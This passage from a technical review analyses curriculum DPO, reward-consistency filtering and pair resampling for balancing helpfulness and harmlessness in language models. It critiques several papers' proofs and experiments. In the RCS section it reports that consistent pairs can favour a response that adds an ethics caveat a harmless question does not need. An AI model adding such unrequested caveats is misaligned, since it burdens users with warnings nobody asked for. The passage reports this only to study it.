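In Pattnaik and colleagues' example, the best response scores 5 and the worst scores 2, so the first round uses a gap of 3. The method sorts pairs separately for each prompt. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that an "easy" pair for one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair for another, and that the pairs within a round come in random order.

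Pattnaik and colleagues sampled 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, ranked the responses by GPT-4's overall score and trained Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then judged the results on four tests. On MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions, it gave scores from 1 to 10. The other three tests measure the win rate against the model before DPO, counting a tie as half a win, on 80 questions (Vicuna), 218 questions (WizardLM) and 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts.

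| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against fourth only | 7.08 | 93.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Best against third only | 7.14 | 88.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| Best against second only | 6.84 | 88.1% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| All three sets, shuffled | 6.91 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| All three sets, one ordered run | 7.04 | 74.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Three rounds, original reference model | 6.94 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
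| Three rounds, reference model replaced | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

The full method, in the last row, did best on three of the four tests. The other rows help show where the gain came from.

Replacing the reference model between the three ordered rounds added 0.49 points on MT-Bench and about five percentage points on each of the other tests, compared with keeping the original reference model throughout. Without that change, the ordered rounds were no better overall than training on only the best-against-fourth pairs, a third of the data, though they clearly beat a run that shuffled all three sets together on WizardLM and UltraFeedback. The shuffled run did worse on every test than the best-against-fourth pairs alone, so the gain did not come from the extra pairs.

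A second experiment, with Mistral-7B and human rankings from the OpenAssistant dataset, gave similar results. Training on shuffled pairs gave an MT-Bench score of 5.44 and an average win rate of about 69% across Vicuna and WizardLM. Training in ordered rounds gave 5.36 and about 70% with the original reference model, and 5.71 and about 76% once the reference model was replaced.

The single ordered run is difficult to interpret. Pattnaik and colleagues describe it as ordered in their method but as randomly batched in their discussion of the results. If it was ordered from easy to hard, the learning rate may have reduced the weight of the hard pairs. The rate rises over the first tenth of the steps and then falls steadily to zero, so with three equal blocks in one run, the first block would get about half of the total step size and the last about an eighth.

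### What replacing the reference model changes

When the current model becomes the new reference model, every implicit reward margin returns to zero and every weight factor to 1/2. Pairs similar to those the model has already learned therefore count fully again. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also starts afresh, so the model can move further from its starting point over the three rounds. Suppose each round had the same reward $r$ and reached its ideal solution. Adding up the three rounds gives

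$$\log \frac{\pi_3(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{3\,r(x,y)}{\beta} + \text{constant},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_3$ the final one. This is the solution of a single round with a penalty of β/3. In practice the rounds use different pairs and stop well before the ideal solution, but part of Curry-DPO's gain may simply be the effect of a weaker penalty.

Isolating the effect of order would require a run that replaces the reference model after each round but presents the pairs in random or reversed order. The comparison above includes no such run, and none with a lower β. Replacing the reference model also did not always help. Pattnaik and colleagues tried sorting each prompt's pairs by the difference between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives the two responses. With that order, replacing the reference model raised the three win rates but lowered the MT-Bench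 score from 7.36 to 7.01.

The Vicuna test also has too few questions to distinguish most of the methods. With 80 questions, a win rate near 85% has a sampling error of about four percentage points. The 4.7-point gain on 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts is much more reliable.

### Curriculum DPO for image generators

*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to models that generate images from a text prompt. Its method keeps the original reference model throughout, so it is a cleaner test of scheduling than Curry-DPO.

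A reward model first scores all the images generated for a prompt, up to 500 of them. The method then forms pairs from the ranked images and divides these pairs into five groups by the gap between the two images. Training begins with the group that has the widest gaps and adds the next group every 400 steps. The easy pairs, which have the widest gaps, stay in the pool, whereas Curry-DPO drops each set after its round. The curriculum affects only the first 1,600 of the 10,000 steps, after which training samples evenly from all five groups.

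A cumulative curriculum weights pairs as well as ordering them, because it changes how often the model sees each one. In the published algorithm, the groups cover equal ranges of rank difference. With 500 images, 36% of the pairs fall into the group with the smallest differences and only 4% into the group with the largest, because few images are that far apart in rank. Over the full run, however, that 4% makes up about 9% of all draws. The figures for the experiments would differ, because Croitoru and colleagues used differences in score there instead of rank.

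They trained two generators, Stable Diffusion and a faster Latent Consistency Model, separately for each of three rewards: how well the image matches the prompt, how attractive it looks, and how likely people are to prefer it. The table gives the average reward on prompts about animals.

| Generator | Reward | Untrained | DPO | Curriculum DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Consistency Model | Match with prompt | 0.724 | 0.750 | 0.755 |
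| Latent Consistency Model | Attractiveness | 6.05 | 6.47 | 6.64 |
| Latent Consistency Model | Human preference | 0.291 | 0.299 | 0.324 |
| Stable Diffusion | Match with prompt | 0.680 | 0.761 | 0.770 |
| Stable Diffusion | Attractiveness | 5.52 | 5.71 | 5.82 |
| Stable Diffusion | Human preference | 0.278 | 0.283 | 0.286 |

Curriculum DPO came first in every row, and Croitoru and colleagues report that its advantage over DPO is statistically significant. The gain varies a lot. For the Latent Consistency Model, Curriculum DPO's human-preference reward was 0.025 higher than DPO's on the animal prompts but only 0.004 higher on a more varied set of 200 prompts.

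Order may not explain the whole difference. Croitoru and colleagues say they set a minimum gap so that the generator doesn't learn from practically indistinguishable images. In the algorithm as written, however, the lower limit of the last group is zero, which excludes only ties. If the experiments used a higher limit for the curriculum but not for ordinary DPO, the comparison also includes the effect of excluding pairs.

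The generators were trained on the rewards in the table, so a human study is a useful check. Nine friends, relatives and collaborators of the researchers rated images from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. They also preferred Curriculum DPO on both matching and attractiveness. But for Stable Diffusion, ordinary DPO lowered the human rating for attractiveness from 3.51 to 2.91 while raising the automatic score. Curriculum DPO reached 3.66, only slightly above the original 3.51. A pair can evidently have a large gap in reward score even when people would judge the images differently.

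### Four responses on two scales

Both methods need a single score for each response. The following example, with invented scores from 0 to 10, shows what happens when each response has two. A user asks how to clear a blocked drain with household chemicals.

| Response | Content | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Full instructions, including a mixture that gives off toxic fumes | 9 | 3 | 6 |
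| E | A safe method, with a warning against mixing products | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| F | A refusal | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| G | Vague advice to combine several products | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Four responses make six pairs. In the next table, each pair lists the response with the higher average first, so a negative gap means that the second response scores higher on that objective. The number in brackets ranks the pairs by absolute gap, from 1 (the largest gap and easiest pair) to 6 (the smallest gap and hardest pair).

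| Pair | Type | Gap in average | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E–G | Consistent | 4.5 (1) | 3 (5) | 6 (3) |
| D–G | Consistent | 3 (2) | 5 (3) | 1 (6) |
| E–F | Conflict | 2.5 (3) | 7 (2) | −2 (5) |
| F–G | Conflict | 2 (4) | −4 (4) | 8 (1) |
| E–D | Conflict | 1.5 (5) | −2 (6) | 5 (4) |
| D–F | Conflict | 1 (6) | 9 (1) | −7 (2) |

The conflict pair D–F is the hardest of the six by average score, the easiest by helpfulness and the second easiest by harmlessness. One response is clearly more helpful and the other is clearly safer, so the two large gaps nearly cancel in the average. Two almost identical responses would also have a small average gap, but their label is unreliable because they hardly differ. A curriculum based on the average would present both kinds of pair last, although more careful annotation could settle only the near-tie. The label on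 D–F flips if helpfulness has less than 44% of the weight.

The average also tends to move consistent pairs towards the front, since their two gaps add up. In this example both consistent pairs come before all four conflict pairs, so a curriculum that appears to sort pairs by difficulty also sorts them by agreement. This doesn't always happen, since a conflict pair with gaps of 9 and −1 would come before a consistent pair with gaps of 1 and 1.

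The order of the pairs also depends on the scale of each score. If the same harmlessness scores were given on a scale from 0 to 1, and a developer averaged them with helpfulness without rescaling, the average gap of D–F would rise from 1 to 4.15, and D–F would go from the hardest pair to the easiest.

Curry-DPO would use only three of the six pairs, and the scale decides which three.

| Scale | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
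|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E over G | E over F | E over D |
| Helpfulness | D over F | D over G | D over E |
| Harmlessness | F over G | F over D | F over E |

Each pair has a different label in every row. If the pairs were sorted by helpfulness, the supposedly easy first round would train the model to give the dangerous instructions instead of refusing. All three rounds would favour the refusal if the pairs were sorted by harmlessness.

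### The assumption of a single quality scale

In the 2024 experiments, the data already fixed the choice of scale. Curry-DPO used GPT-4's overall UltraFeedback scores, so its curriculum probably included many conflict pairs like those Zhang and colleagues later counted in that dataset, placed according to how GPT-4 had weighed the aspects. Croitoru and colleagues had three scales but trained a separate generator for each, so no run had to deal with an image pair being easy on one scale and hard on another.

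Pattnaik and colleagues tested safety with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Curry-DPO had a win rate of 69.0%, compared with 59.4% for DPO trained on a single set of pairs. The two models differed in their pairs, rounds and reference models, so the result doesn't show that ordering pairs by overall quality protects harmlessness. In one published example, the Curry-DPO model's response contained a warning about self-harm followed by the requested lyrics promoting it.

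A common scale is even harder to assume when pairs come from several datasets. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of two responses. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to labels that reflect helpfulness. Sorting the combined pairs by the size of their score gaps would not correct these differences in the labels.

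## Reward consistency as a test for conflict pairs (2025 to 2026)

A curriculum that sorts pairs by score gap depends on the scale of each score. The reward-consistency rule avoids this problem because it uses only the signs of the gaps. For $K$ objectives, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, defined a reward-consistent pair by the condition

$$r_j(x,y_w) > r_j(x,y_l) \quad \text{for all } j = 1,\dots,K.$$

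They reasoned that if the chosen response is worse on some objective, training on the pair may make the model worse on that objective too. Rescaling an objective's scores never changes the test's result, because the order of the responses stays the same. Of the six pairs in the drain-cleaning example, only E–G and D–G can pass, and the other four fail whichever response is labelled as chosen. But the test ignores the size of the gaps, so a pair with gaps of +0.1 and +0.1 passes, while one with gaps of +9 and −0.1 fails.

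Because ties also fail, the test can be very strict when scores take few values. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), answers to mathematics problems earn separate rewards of 0 or 1 for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A pair of these answers passes the strict rule only if one answer earns all three rewards and the other earns none. *GPDPO* (2026) gives counts from a reinforcement learning experiment on tool use, with one reward for correctness and one for length. In 52,421 comparisons, one response was at least as good on both rewards and better on at least one, but it was strictly better on both in only 6,374 (about 12%). Each comparison involves a response that a conflict filter had removed, so the share may differ for responses in general.

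### How the claims changed between the two versions

Xu and colleagues released the first version of their paper in April 2025 and a revised one in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. The definition and the two-objective proof stayed the same, but the claims became stronger. In 2025 they claimed that consistent pairs limit how much performance degrades during training for several objectives. In the 2026 abstract, they claim to prove that a pair mitigates conflicts if and only if it is consistent, "thereby ensuring improvement across all objectives during optimization". They also added a proof for three objectives.

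The main reported gain rose from 13.37 percentage points in sequential training to 23.07 in simultaneous training, so the rise reflects a change of experiment. Both numbers are averages over the harmless rate and the win rate, and both measure new pairs built to be reward-consistent against the unaltered data.

The share of HelpSteer2 pairs that fail the test also changed, from 40% in 2025 to 60% in 2026. The two figures add up to 100%, so one version may have reported the share of consistent pairs by mistake, although a different scorer could also explain the change.

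### Lemma 1 and its proof

Xu and colleagues base their theoretical claim on Lemma 1, which is about the gradient of a single pair under a loss like MODPO's. Let $G_1$ be the gradient for the current objective and $G_{1+2}$ the gradient for both objectives together. They call the difference $\Delta G_2 = G_{1+2} - G_1$ the additional gradient from the second objective. The lemma is that $G_1 \cdot \Delta G_2 \ge 0$ if and only if the pair is reward-consistent.

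To prove this, they differentiate the MODPO loss and obtain the gradient given earlier, in which the second score affects only the weight factor. They conclude that MODPO and SPO already handle conflicts by giving consistent pairs more weight than conflict pairs.

To see what the lemma adds, write $d = \nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)$. Both gradients are then multiples of $d$, say $G_1 = -c_1 d$ and $G_{1+2} = -c_{12}\, d$ with positive $c_1$ and $c_{12}$, and

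$$G_1 \cdot \Delta G_2 = c_1\,(c_{12} - c_1)\,\lVert d \rVert^2.$$

The sign depends only on whether $c_{12}$ is larger than $c_1$. So the lemma is equivalent to the claim that including the second score increases a pair's weight exactly when the pair is consistent.

Whether this is true depends on $G_1$, which the proof does not define explicitly. If $G_1$ is the MODPO gradient with the second score gap set to zero, then $c_{12}$ exceeds $c_1$ exactly when the actual second score gap is positive, and the lemma holds except for ties. A tied pair satisfies the inequality because its product is zero, but it is not consistent under the strict definition.

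If $G_1$ is instead the ordinary DPO gradient, the lemma fails in both directions. At the start of training with equal weights, a conflict pair with a gap of −1 has $c_{12} = 0.54\beta$ and $c_1 = 0.5\beta$, so the product is positive even though the objectives disagree. Later in training, a consistent pair can give a negative product. For example, at $\beta m = 2.86$, the value from Liu and Yan's DPO run, a pair with a gap of +1 has $c_{12} = 0.018\beta$ and $c_1 = 0.054\beta$. This happens because MODPO divides the margin by $w_1$, so with equal weights its coefficient shrinks faster than DPO's as the margin grows.

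Under either reading, $\Delta G_2$ is not the gradient from training for the second objective alone. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives that gradient when each objective has its own labels. Let $q = \sigma(\beta m)$ be the model's current preference for the first response and $p_k$ the probability that a label for objective $k$ favours it. The expected update for objective $k$ is proportional to $(p_k - q)\,d$, where $d$ now favours the first response. All objectives share the direction $d$, as in MODPO, but here the multiplier $p_k - q$ can be negative.

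In this setting, two objectives can prefer the same response and still have conflicting gradients. Suppose one objective labels the first response as chosen with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.9. Once the model's own probability of preferring that response reaches 0.8, the 0.7 objective pushes it down towards 0.7 and the 0.9 objective pushes it up towards 0.9.

### The three-objective case

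For three objectives, Xu and colleagues subtract a second offset inside the sigmoid. At the start of training the weight factor is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_2\Delta_2 + w_3\Delta_3}{w_1}\right),$$

where $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the score gaps on the second and third objectives. They conclude that the size of the gradient increases only when the pair is reward-consistent. A few numbers show that this is wrong. The table uses equal weights, which are also the setting that Xu and colleagues give for MODPO with three objectives. A pair with no gap on either objective has a factor of 0.50.

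| Second gap | Third gap | Consistent | Weight factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | 0.88 |
| +1 | −0.5 | No | 0.62 |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | Yes | 0.55 |
| +1 | −1 | No | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | −1 | No | 0.38 |

The pair with gaps of +1 and −0.5 is a conflict pair, yet its factor rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and it gets more weight than the consistent pair with two small gaps. The factor depends on the weighted sum of the gaps, so a large advantage on one objective can outweigh a disadvantage on another. If the two gaps were independent, had the same distribution and were equally likely to be positive or negative, about half of all pairs would gain weight but only a quarter would be consistent.

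The printed three-objective formula also has a sign error. It contains $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the whole expression inside the loss's sigmoid, but the two-objective proof correctly has $\sigma(-z)$. As printed, the formula would give consistent pairs less weight.

The converse does hold, because a consistent pair gains weight whatever positive weights the developer gives the objectives. Whether a conflict pair gains or loses weight depends on that choice. With gaps of +1 and −0.5, it gains as long as the third objective has less than twice the weight of the second. The claim would therefore be correct, except for pairs with ties, if it required the increase to hold for every choice of positive weights.

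The mistake matters because a larger weight on a conflict pair strengthens an update towards a response that is worse on one objective. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who proposed a method for combining the gradients of conflicting objectives, similarly argue that weighted losses in general may not produce an update that improves every objective.

### From one pair to a trained model

Even where Lemma 1 holds, training on a consistent pair can lower the model's average score on one of the objectives, even for the prompt the pair comes from. Suppose the model answers the sibling marriage prompt with response A with probability 0.20, B with 0.05 and the bare refusal C with 0.75. Training on the consistent pair A–B raises A and lowers B. If it doubles A's weight relative to C and halves B's, the probabilities become 0.34, 0.02 and 0.64. Average helpfulness rises from 0.445 to 0.470, but average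 harmlessness falls from 0.970 to 0.962, because most of A's extra probability comes from C, which is not in the pair and is the most harmless of the three.

Liu and Yan needed more assumptions to get from a pair's gradient to a change in the model's average score. They assume that steps are small, that the average is smooth, and that learning a pair moves the average score for its prompt in the same direction as the pair's score gap. The example above violates the last assumption. That assumption may hold for most pairs in practice, but it depends on the model and all its likely responses, so a pair's two scores are not enough to check it.

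The argument also doesn't cover effects across prompts, because Lemma 1 compares two gradients of the same pair. A training step on one pair changes the margin of a second pair roughly in proportion to the inner product of their gradient directions. If the inner product is negative, learning the first pair partly reverses the second. For example, consistent pairs that favour detailed answers to harmless questions could make the model more willing to answer dangerous ones.

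The lemma also assumes that the reward models' scores are correct. Xu and colleagues argue that their approach tolerates noise because it relies on yes-or-no judgements of consistency, which small scoring errors rarely change. This argument is reasonable for pairs with large score gaps. When the gap is near zero, however, a small error can reverse its sign, and hard filtering then drops a useful pair or keeps a harmful one at full weight. The same error would barely change the pair's weight in MODPO.

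The harmlessness reward model that Lou and colleagues tested matched 71% of held-out labels. As a rough calculation, if 60% of a dataset's pairs were really in conflict and a scorer correctly classified 71% of those pairs and 71% of the others, 38% of the pairs that passed the filter would still be conflict pairs.

### Training on consistent and conflict pairs separately

Xu and colleagues also tested the criterion directly. They ran the second, helpfulness round of sequential DPO three times, each time starting from the Llama 3 model already trained on 10,000 harmlessness pairs. One run used the whole helpfulness dataset, another used only the pairs that met the criterion, and the third used only the pairs that failed it.

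They used Llama Guard 3 to measure the harmless rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of the starting model on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They instructed GPT-4o to consider only how well an answer addressed the question, even if the answer was harmful.

| Second round of training | Harmless rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
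| None (harmlessness-trained reference model) | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All helpfulness pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Conflict pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

The model trained only on consistent pairs kept the reference model's harmless rate, while the one trained on all pairs lost 34 points. The first model scored 0.58 points higher than the reference model, but that is a difference of three answers out of 520, so it is no evidence that consistent pairs made the model safer. Training on conflict pairs alone lowered the harmless rate below the starting model's 46.73%, which reversed the entire gain from the first round.

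Training only on consistent pairs lost most of the gain in helpfulness. It raised the win rate by 7.5 points, about a fifth of the 36.4-point gain from training on all pairs. At 43.35%, the filtered model still lost more comparisons than it won against a model not yet trained on any preference pairs. It nonetheless has the best average of the four when the two measures are weighted equally, at 67.2 compared with 64.4 for training on all pairs. It stays ahead of the all-pairs model as long as harmlessness has more than 46% of the weight.

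The result doesn't confirm Lemma 1, because the second round used ordinary DPO, whose loss contains no second score. Also, all the AdvBench requests were outside the training data, so the harmless rate reflects effects across prompts, which the lemma doesn't cover. The experiment is independent evidence that the criterion can be useful.

The choice of scorer may explain much of the pattern. Xu and colleagues took the helpfulness order from the dataset's labels and scored harmlessness by the log-probability ratio between the reference model and the starting model. A pair's harmlessness gap is therefore proportional to $m_{\text{old}}$, the first-round margin in SPO's loss. A helpfulness pair passes the test if harmlessness training had already shifted the model towards the chosen response. Hard filtering removes the pairs that fail, whereas SPO would only reduce their weight.

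Training on these pairs pushes the model further in the direction it had already moved, so its harmless rate should hold up even if the log-probability ratio were a poor measure of harmlessness. The small gain in helpfulness is also unsurprising. The first round had made the model less helpful, and the filter removes the pairs most likely to reverse this loss, namely those on which the first round had favoured the less helpful response.

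### The dataset and the size of the subsets

The experiment's helpfulness dataset was almost certainly UltraFeedback, although the 2026 version names UltraFeedback in the main text and HelpSteer2 in the appendix. The results for all helpfulness pairs are identical to those of Xu and colleagues' sequential UltraFeedback run and clearly different from those of their HelpSteer2 run. The appendix also cites the UltraFeedback paper as its source for HelpSteer2. The sizes of the subsets therefore can't be worked out from the shares of consistent pairs given for HelpSteer2.

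The appendix doesn't give the subsets' sizes either, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If each run made the same number of passes over its data, a smaller subset also meant fewer updates. A model that trains less stays closer to its reference model, which would both protect harmlessness and limit the gain in helpfulness. A run on a random subset of the same size would have separated this effect from the effect of consistency, but Xu and colleagues don't report one. They suggested in 2025 that the filtered model was less helpful because it had lost useful information, and that a smaller dataset leads to a smaller improvement.

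But subset size cannot explain all of the results. The conflict pairs were also only part of the dataset, and training on them lowered the harmless rate by 13 points more than training on the whole dataset did. It also gave a win rate about two points higher, but that difference is within sampling error.

A later ablation by Xu and colleagues is a partial control. They sampled new responses to HelpSteer2 prompts and picked a random consistent pair for each prompt, so the dataset did not shrink. The resulting model had a harmless rate of 86.73% and a win rate of 55.04%. Its gain in win rate was 79% of the gain from the unaltered HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with about 20% in the filtering experiment. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the responses and the dataset were different. Still, the comparison suggests that the filtered model's low win rate came largely from having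 too few pairs, or from the particular responses in them, and that requiring consistency reduces the win rate much less.

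## Building new pairs on which the objectives agree (2025 to 2026)

Hard filtering shrinks the dataset, and the model that Xu and colleagues trained on the remaining pairs became only slightly more helpful. Two research groups therefore had the language model write new responses, from which they built pairs on which the objectives agree. One group's method, SIPO, adds new pairs only where the objectives conflict on the original pair, while the other's, reward consistency sampling (RCS), rebuilds the whole dataset. A third group later rewrote the prompts as well.

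### Conflict pairs at a fixed dataset size

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, first measured the effect of conflict pairs by training models on equal-sized sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had conflicting labels. Each pair had one label per objective. They trained the models with MODPO and with DPO soups, which averages the parameters of separate DPO models.

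The Pareto front fell for both methods and on both datasets as the share of conflict pairs rose. When 90% of pairs were conflict pairs, the front of DPO soups came close to the performance of the model before preference training. This is expected, because opposite labels move the two models in opposite directions and averaging the models cancels much of the change.

Training sets with fewer conflicts also produced narrower fronts, so changing the weights affected the model less. Li and colleagues suspect that such data are less versatile. For DPO soups, a simpler explanation is that without any conflict pairs, both objectives have identical labels, so the method trains the same model twice and averaging the two copies gives the same model.

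Conflict pairs with labels for both objectives can also carry information about the trade-off. Suppose a developer adds the two DPO losses with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. On a conflict pair, the sum is

$$-w_1 \log \sigma(\beta m) - w_2 \log \sigma(-\beta m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = w_1$. The pair therefore trains the model to prefer the first response with probability $w_1$. With equal weights that means no preference, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the pair has a clear target. Li and colleagues describe the two losses as exact negatives of each other, which would leave no such minimum.

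They found conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness in 53.83% of the pairs in a dataset they call BeaverTails-10K. Their link leads to the 10,000-pair release of PKU-SafeRLHF, where Liu and Yan found conflicts in only 2.5% of pairs, using a safety score instead of the harmlessness label. In HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, the share of conflicting pairs rose from 11.86% with three objectives to 17.94% with five.

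### SIPO: sampling, revising and filtering

SIPO looks for a response that beats both responses in a conflict pair on every objective. It has five steps:

1. Train one DPO model per objective on the original labels.
2. Generate new responses by mixing the next-token predictions of these models under several sets of weights. This decoding method, called MOD, comes from Ruizhe Shi and colleagues (2024).
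3. Have the models write three suggestions for improving each response, and then a revised version.
4. Score all responses with the DPO models and with weighted averages of their parameters. Keep a new response only if it beats both originals on every score, and if several do, take the one with the highest average.
5. Train each model further on two new pairs, in which the new response is preferred to each of the originals. An extra term in the loss directly raises the probability of the new response.

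One of Li and colleagues' examples is a question about how the United States should prevent people on welfare from having children. The original response recommends family support, tax credits for delaying childbirth, and access to contraception. The review advises against judging or restricting reproductive choices. The revised response opens with a sentence about the right to make such choices, then repeats most of the original word for word. A pair like this isolates the intended change much better than two unrelated responses would.

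On PKU-SafeRLHF, 2,500 conflict pairs yielded 2,102 new responses that passed the filter (84%). On HelpSteer, where the objectives were correctness and verbosity, 582 conflict pairs yielded 369 (63%). Li and colleagues call these responses Pareto-optimal, but passing the filter only shows that they dominate the two originals according to the DPO models, so a still better response may exist.

Scores from an external reward model only partly matched the filter's judgments. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored 6% higher on correctness and 27% higher on verbosity than the better of the two original groups. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they were more harmless but averaged 0.4 points lower on helpfulness than the responses originally labelled more helpful. Many of the supposedly consistent pairs may therefore still have been conflict pairs by the external model's scores.

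The trained models nevertheless had a better Pareto front than MODPO, DPO soups and MOD on both datasets. Li and colleagues report average gains over the baselines of 2.1 in helpfulness reward and 3.0 in harmlessness reward on PKU-SafeRLHF. SIPO also uses MOD to generate its final answers, so the closest comparison is MOD without the extra training. The improvement over MOD on PKU-SafeRLHF was mostly in helpfulness.

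Replacing the filter with a random choice of the same number of responses hurt performance more than leaving out the revision step. On HelpSteer, the unfiltered version was worse than MOD at some weights. When Li and colleagues applied SIPO to pairs that were already consistent, the results did not improve and were sometimes worse than MOD's, so the gains on conflict pairs probably don't come just from additional training on the model's own revised answers.

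### Reward consistency sampling

RCS samples new responses instead of revising existing ones. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and added the two from the original pair, which gave 45 possible pairs. Reward models score the ten responses, and RCS discards every pair that cannot pass the consistency test.

It then chooses the remaining pair with the largest score gap. Sequential training uses the gap on the objective currently being trained, while simultaneous training uses the gap in the weighted average. Every prompt with at least one consistent pair therefore stays in the dataset.

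Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with a software developer's question about getting the most out of OpenAI's GPT. The original chosen response gives practical tips. The new one also advises respecting ethical guidelines and not generating harmful or illegal content. It presumably scores higher on harmlessness for that reason, although the question was harmless. A consistent pair can therefore favor a response with a caveat the user doesn't need.

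In sequential training on UltraFeedback, RCS raised the harmless rate from 56.53% with the unaltered pairs to 84.42%, while the win rate fell from 72.29% to 71.13%. The average of the two rose by 13.37 points. Xu and colleagues also trained with SPO on the RCS pairs, which gave a harmless rate of 88.07% and a win rate of 69.19%. In their 2025 version, MODPO on RCS pairs reached 65.00% and 81.42%, respectively. The new pairs can evidently be combined with a multi-objective loss, though the loss still shifts the balance between the objectives.

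### How much the consistency rule contributes

The larger gain of 23.07 points comes from training on PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback prompts simultaneously. Interpreting it requires separating the effect of the consistency rule from that of RCS's other changes. Xu and colleagues provide a suitable control, RSDPO-W, which they adapted from a method by Saeed Khaki and colleagues (2024). It uses the same sampling and scoring but pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, whether or not the objectives agree.

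| Training | Harmless rate | Win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, unaltered pairs | 56.15% | 71.05% | 63.60 |
| MODPO | 69.42% | 75.03% | 72.23 |
| Gupta and colleagues' online DPO | 95.00% | 69.06% | 82.03 |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 90.19% | 74.03% | 82.11 |
| RSDPO-W | 94.03% | 70.06% | 82.04 |
| RCS | 96.34% | 77.01% | 86.67 |

RSDPO-W already reaches an average of 82.04, so resampling and rescoring account for 18.44 of the 23.07 points. The consistency rule adds the other 4.63. Online DPO and GRPO, which also learn from newly sampled responses, have almost the same average as RSDPO-W.

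The two steps improve different measures:

| Change | Harmless rate | Win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unaltered pairs to RSDPO-W | +37.88 | −0.99 | +18.44 |
| From RSDPO-W to RCS | +2.31 | +6.95 | +4.63 |

Nearly all of the improvement in harmlessness comes from resampling and rescoring, while the rule mainly improves helpfulness. The 6.95-point difference is too large to be sampling error on 805 questions. The difference in harmless rate is 12 of 520 answers.

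The rule probably changes only a minority of the pairs. If two objectives had unrelated, normally distributed scores on the same scale, the responses with the highest and lowest average scores among ten responses would form a conflict pair for roughly 6% of prompts. The share would be about a third if the scores had a correlation of about −0.65, which is close to what Lee and colleagues measured for helpfulness and harmlessness. Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs differed between the two methods.

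The learning rate also complicates the comparison with unaltered data. Xu and colleagues list a rate of 0.0001 for the unaltered UltraFeedback pairs and 0.00002 for the RCS pairs. For HelpSteer2, the rates differ by a factor of ten. A lower learning rate, like training on fewer pairs, can preserve harmlessness learned in an earlier round. Xu and colleagues list no separate rate for RSDPO-W, so it is unclear whether the learning rate also affects the 4.63 points.

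### Removing one condition at a time

In sequential training on HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues also tested RCS without the consistency rule (NRCS). The table compares NRCS with their run on random consistent pairs (ORCS).

| Pairs | Consistency required | Pair chosen by | Harmless rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | No | Original label | 71.24% | 60.24% |
| RSDPO-W | No | Largest gap in average | 80.76% | 55.40% |
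| NRCS | No | Largest helpfulness gap | 70.00% | 69.56% |
| ORCS | Yes | Random choice | 86.73% | 55.04% |
| RCS | Yes | Largest helpfulness gap | 84.15% | 62.85% |

NRCS and RCS differ only in the rule. Here the rule raises the harmless rate by 14 points and lowers the win rate by almost 7 points. This is the reverse of its main effect in simultaneous training.

The likely reason is that the rule corrects for what each way of choosing pairs misses. Choosing pairs by helpfulness gap can favour a response that is much more helpful but also more harmful. Choosing by average gap can favour a refusal that is far more harmless but less helpful than the alternative. The rule removes both kinds of pair. If this is right, the benefit of consistency depends on how one would otherwise choose the pairs. Examining the removed pairs would settle the question, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing so.

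RCS has the highest average in the table, 73.50 compared with 69.78 for NRCS, but a developer who gives helpfulness more than 68% of the weight would do better with NRCS.

### Three and four objectives

Xu and colleagues repeated the simultaneous experiment with truthfulness as a third objective and conciseness as a fourth. They measured conciseness by average answer length.

| Objectives | Measure | Unaltered pairs | RSDPO-W | RCS |
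|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Harmless rate | 53.07% | 87.88% | 92.30% |
| Three | Win rate | 70.06% | 71.05% | 74.90% |
| Three | TruthfulQA | 57.03% | 66.19% | 68.89% |
| Four | Harmless rate | 49.88% | 96.15% | 99.23% |
| Four | Win rate | 64.34% | 60.12% | 64.84% |
| Four | TruthfulQA | 57.10% | 68.02% | 71.85% |
| Four | Average length | 1,371 | 1,268 | 1,234 |

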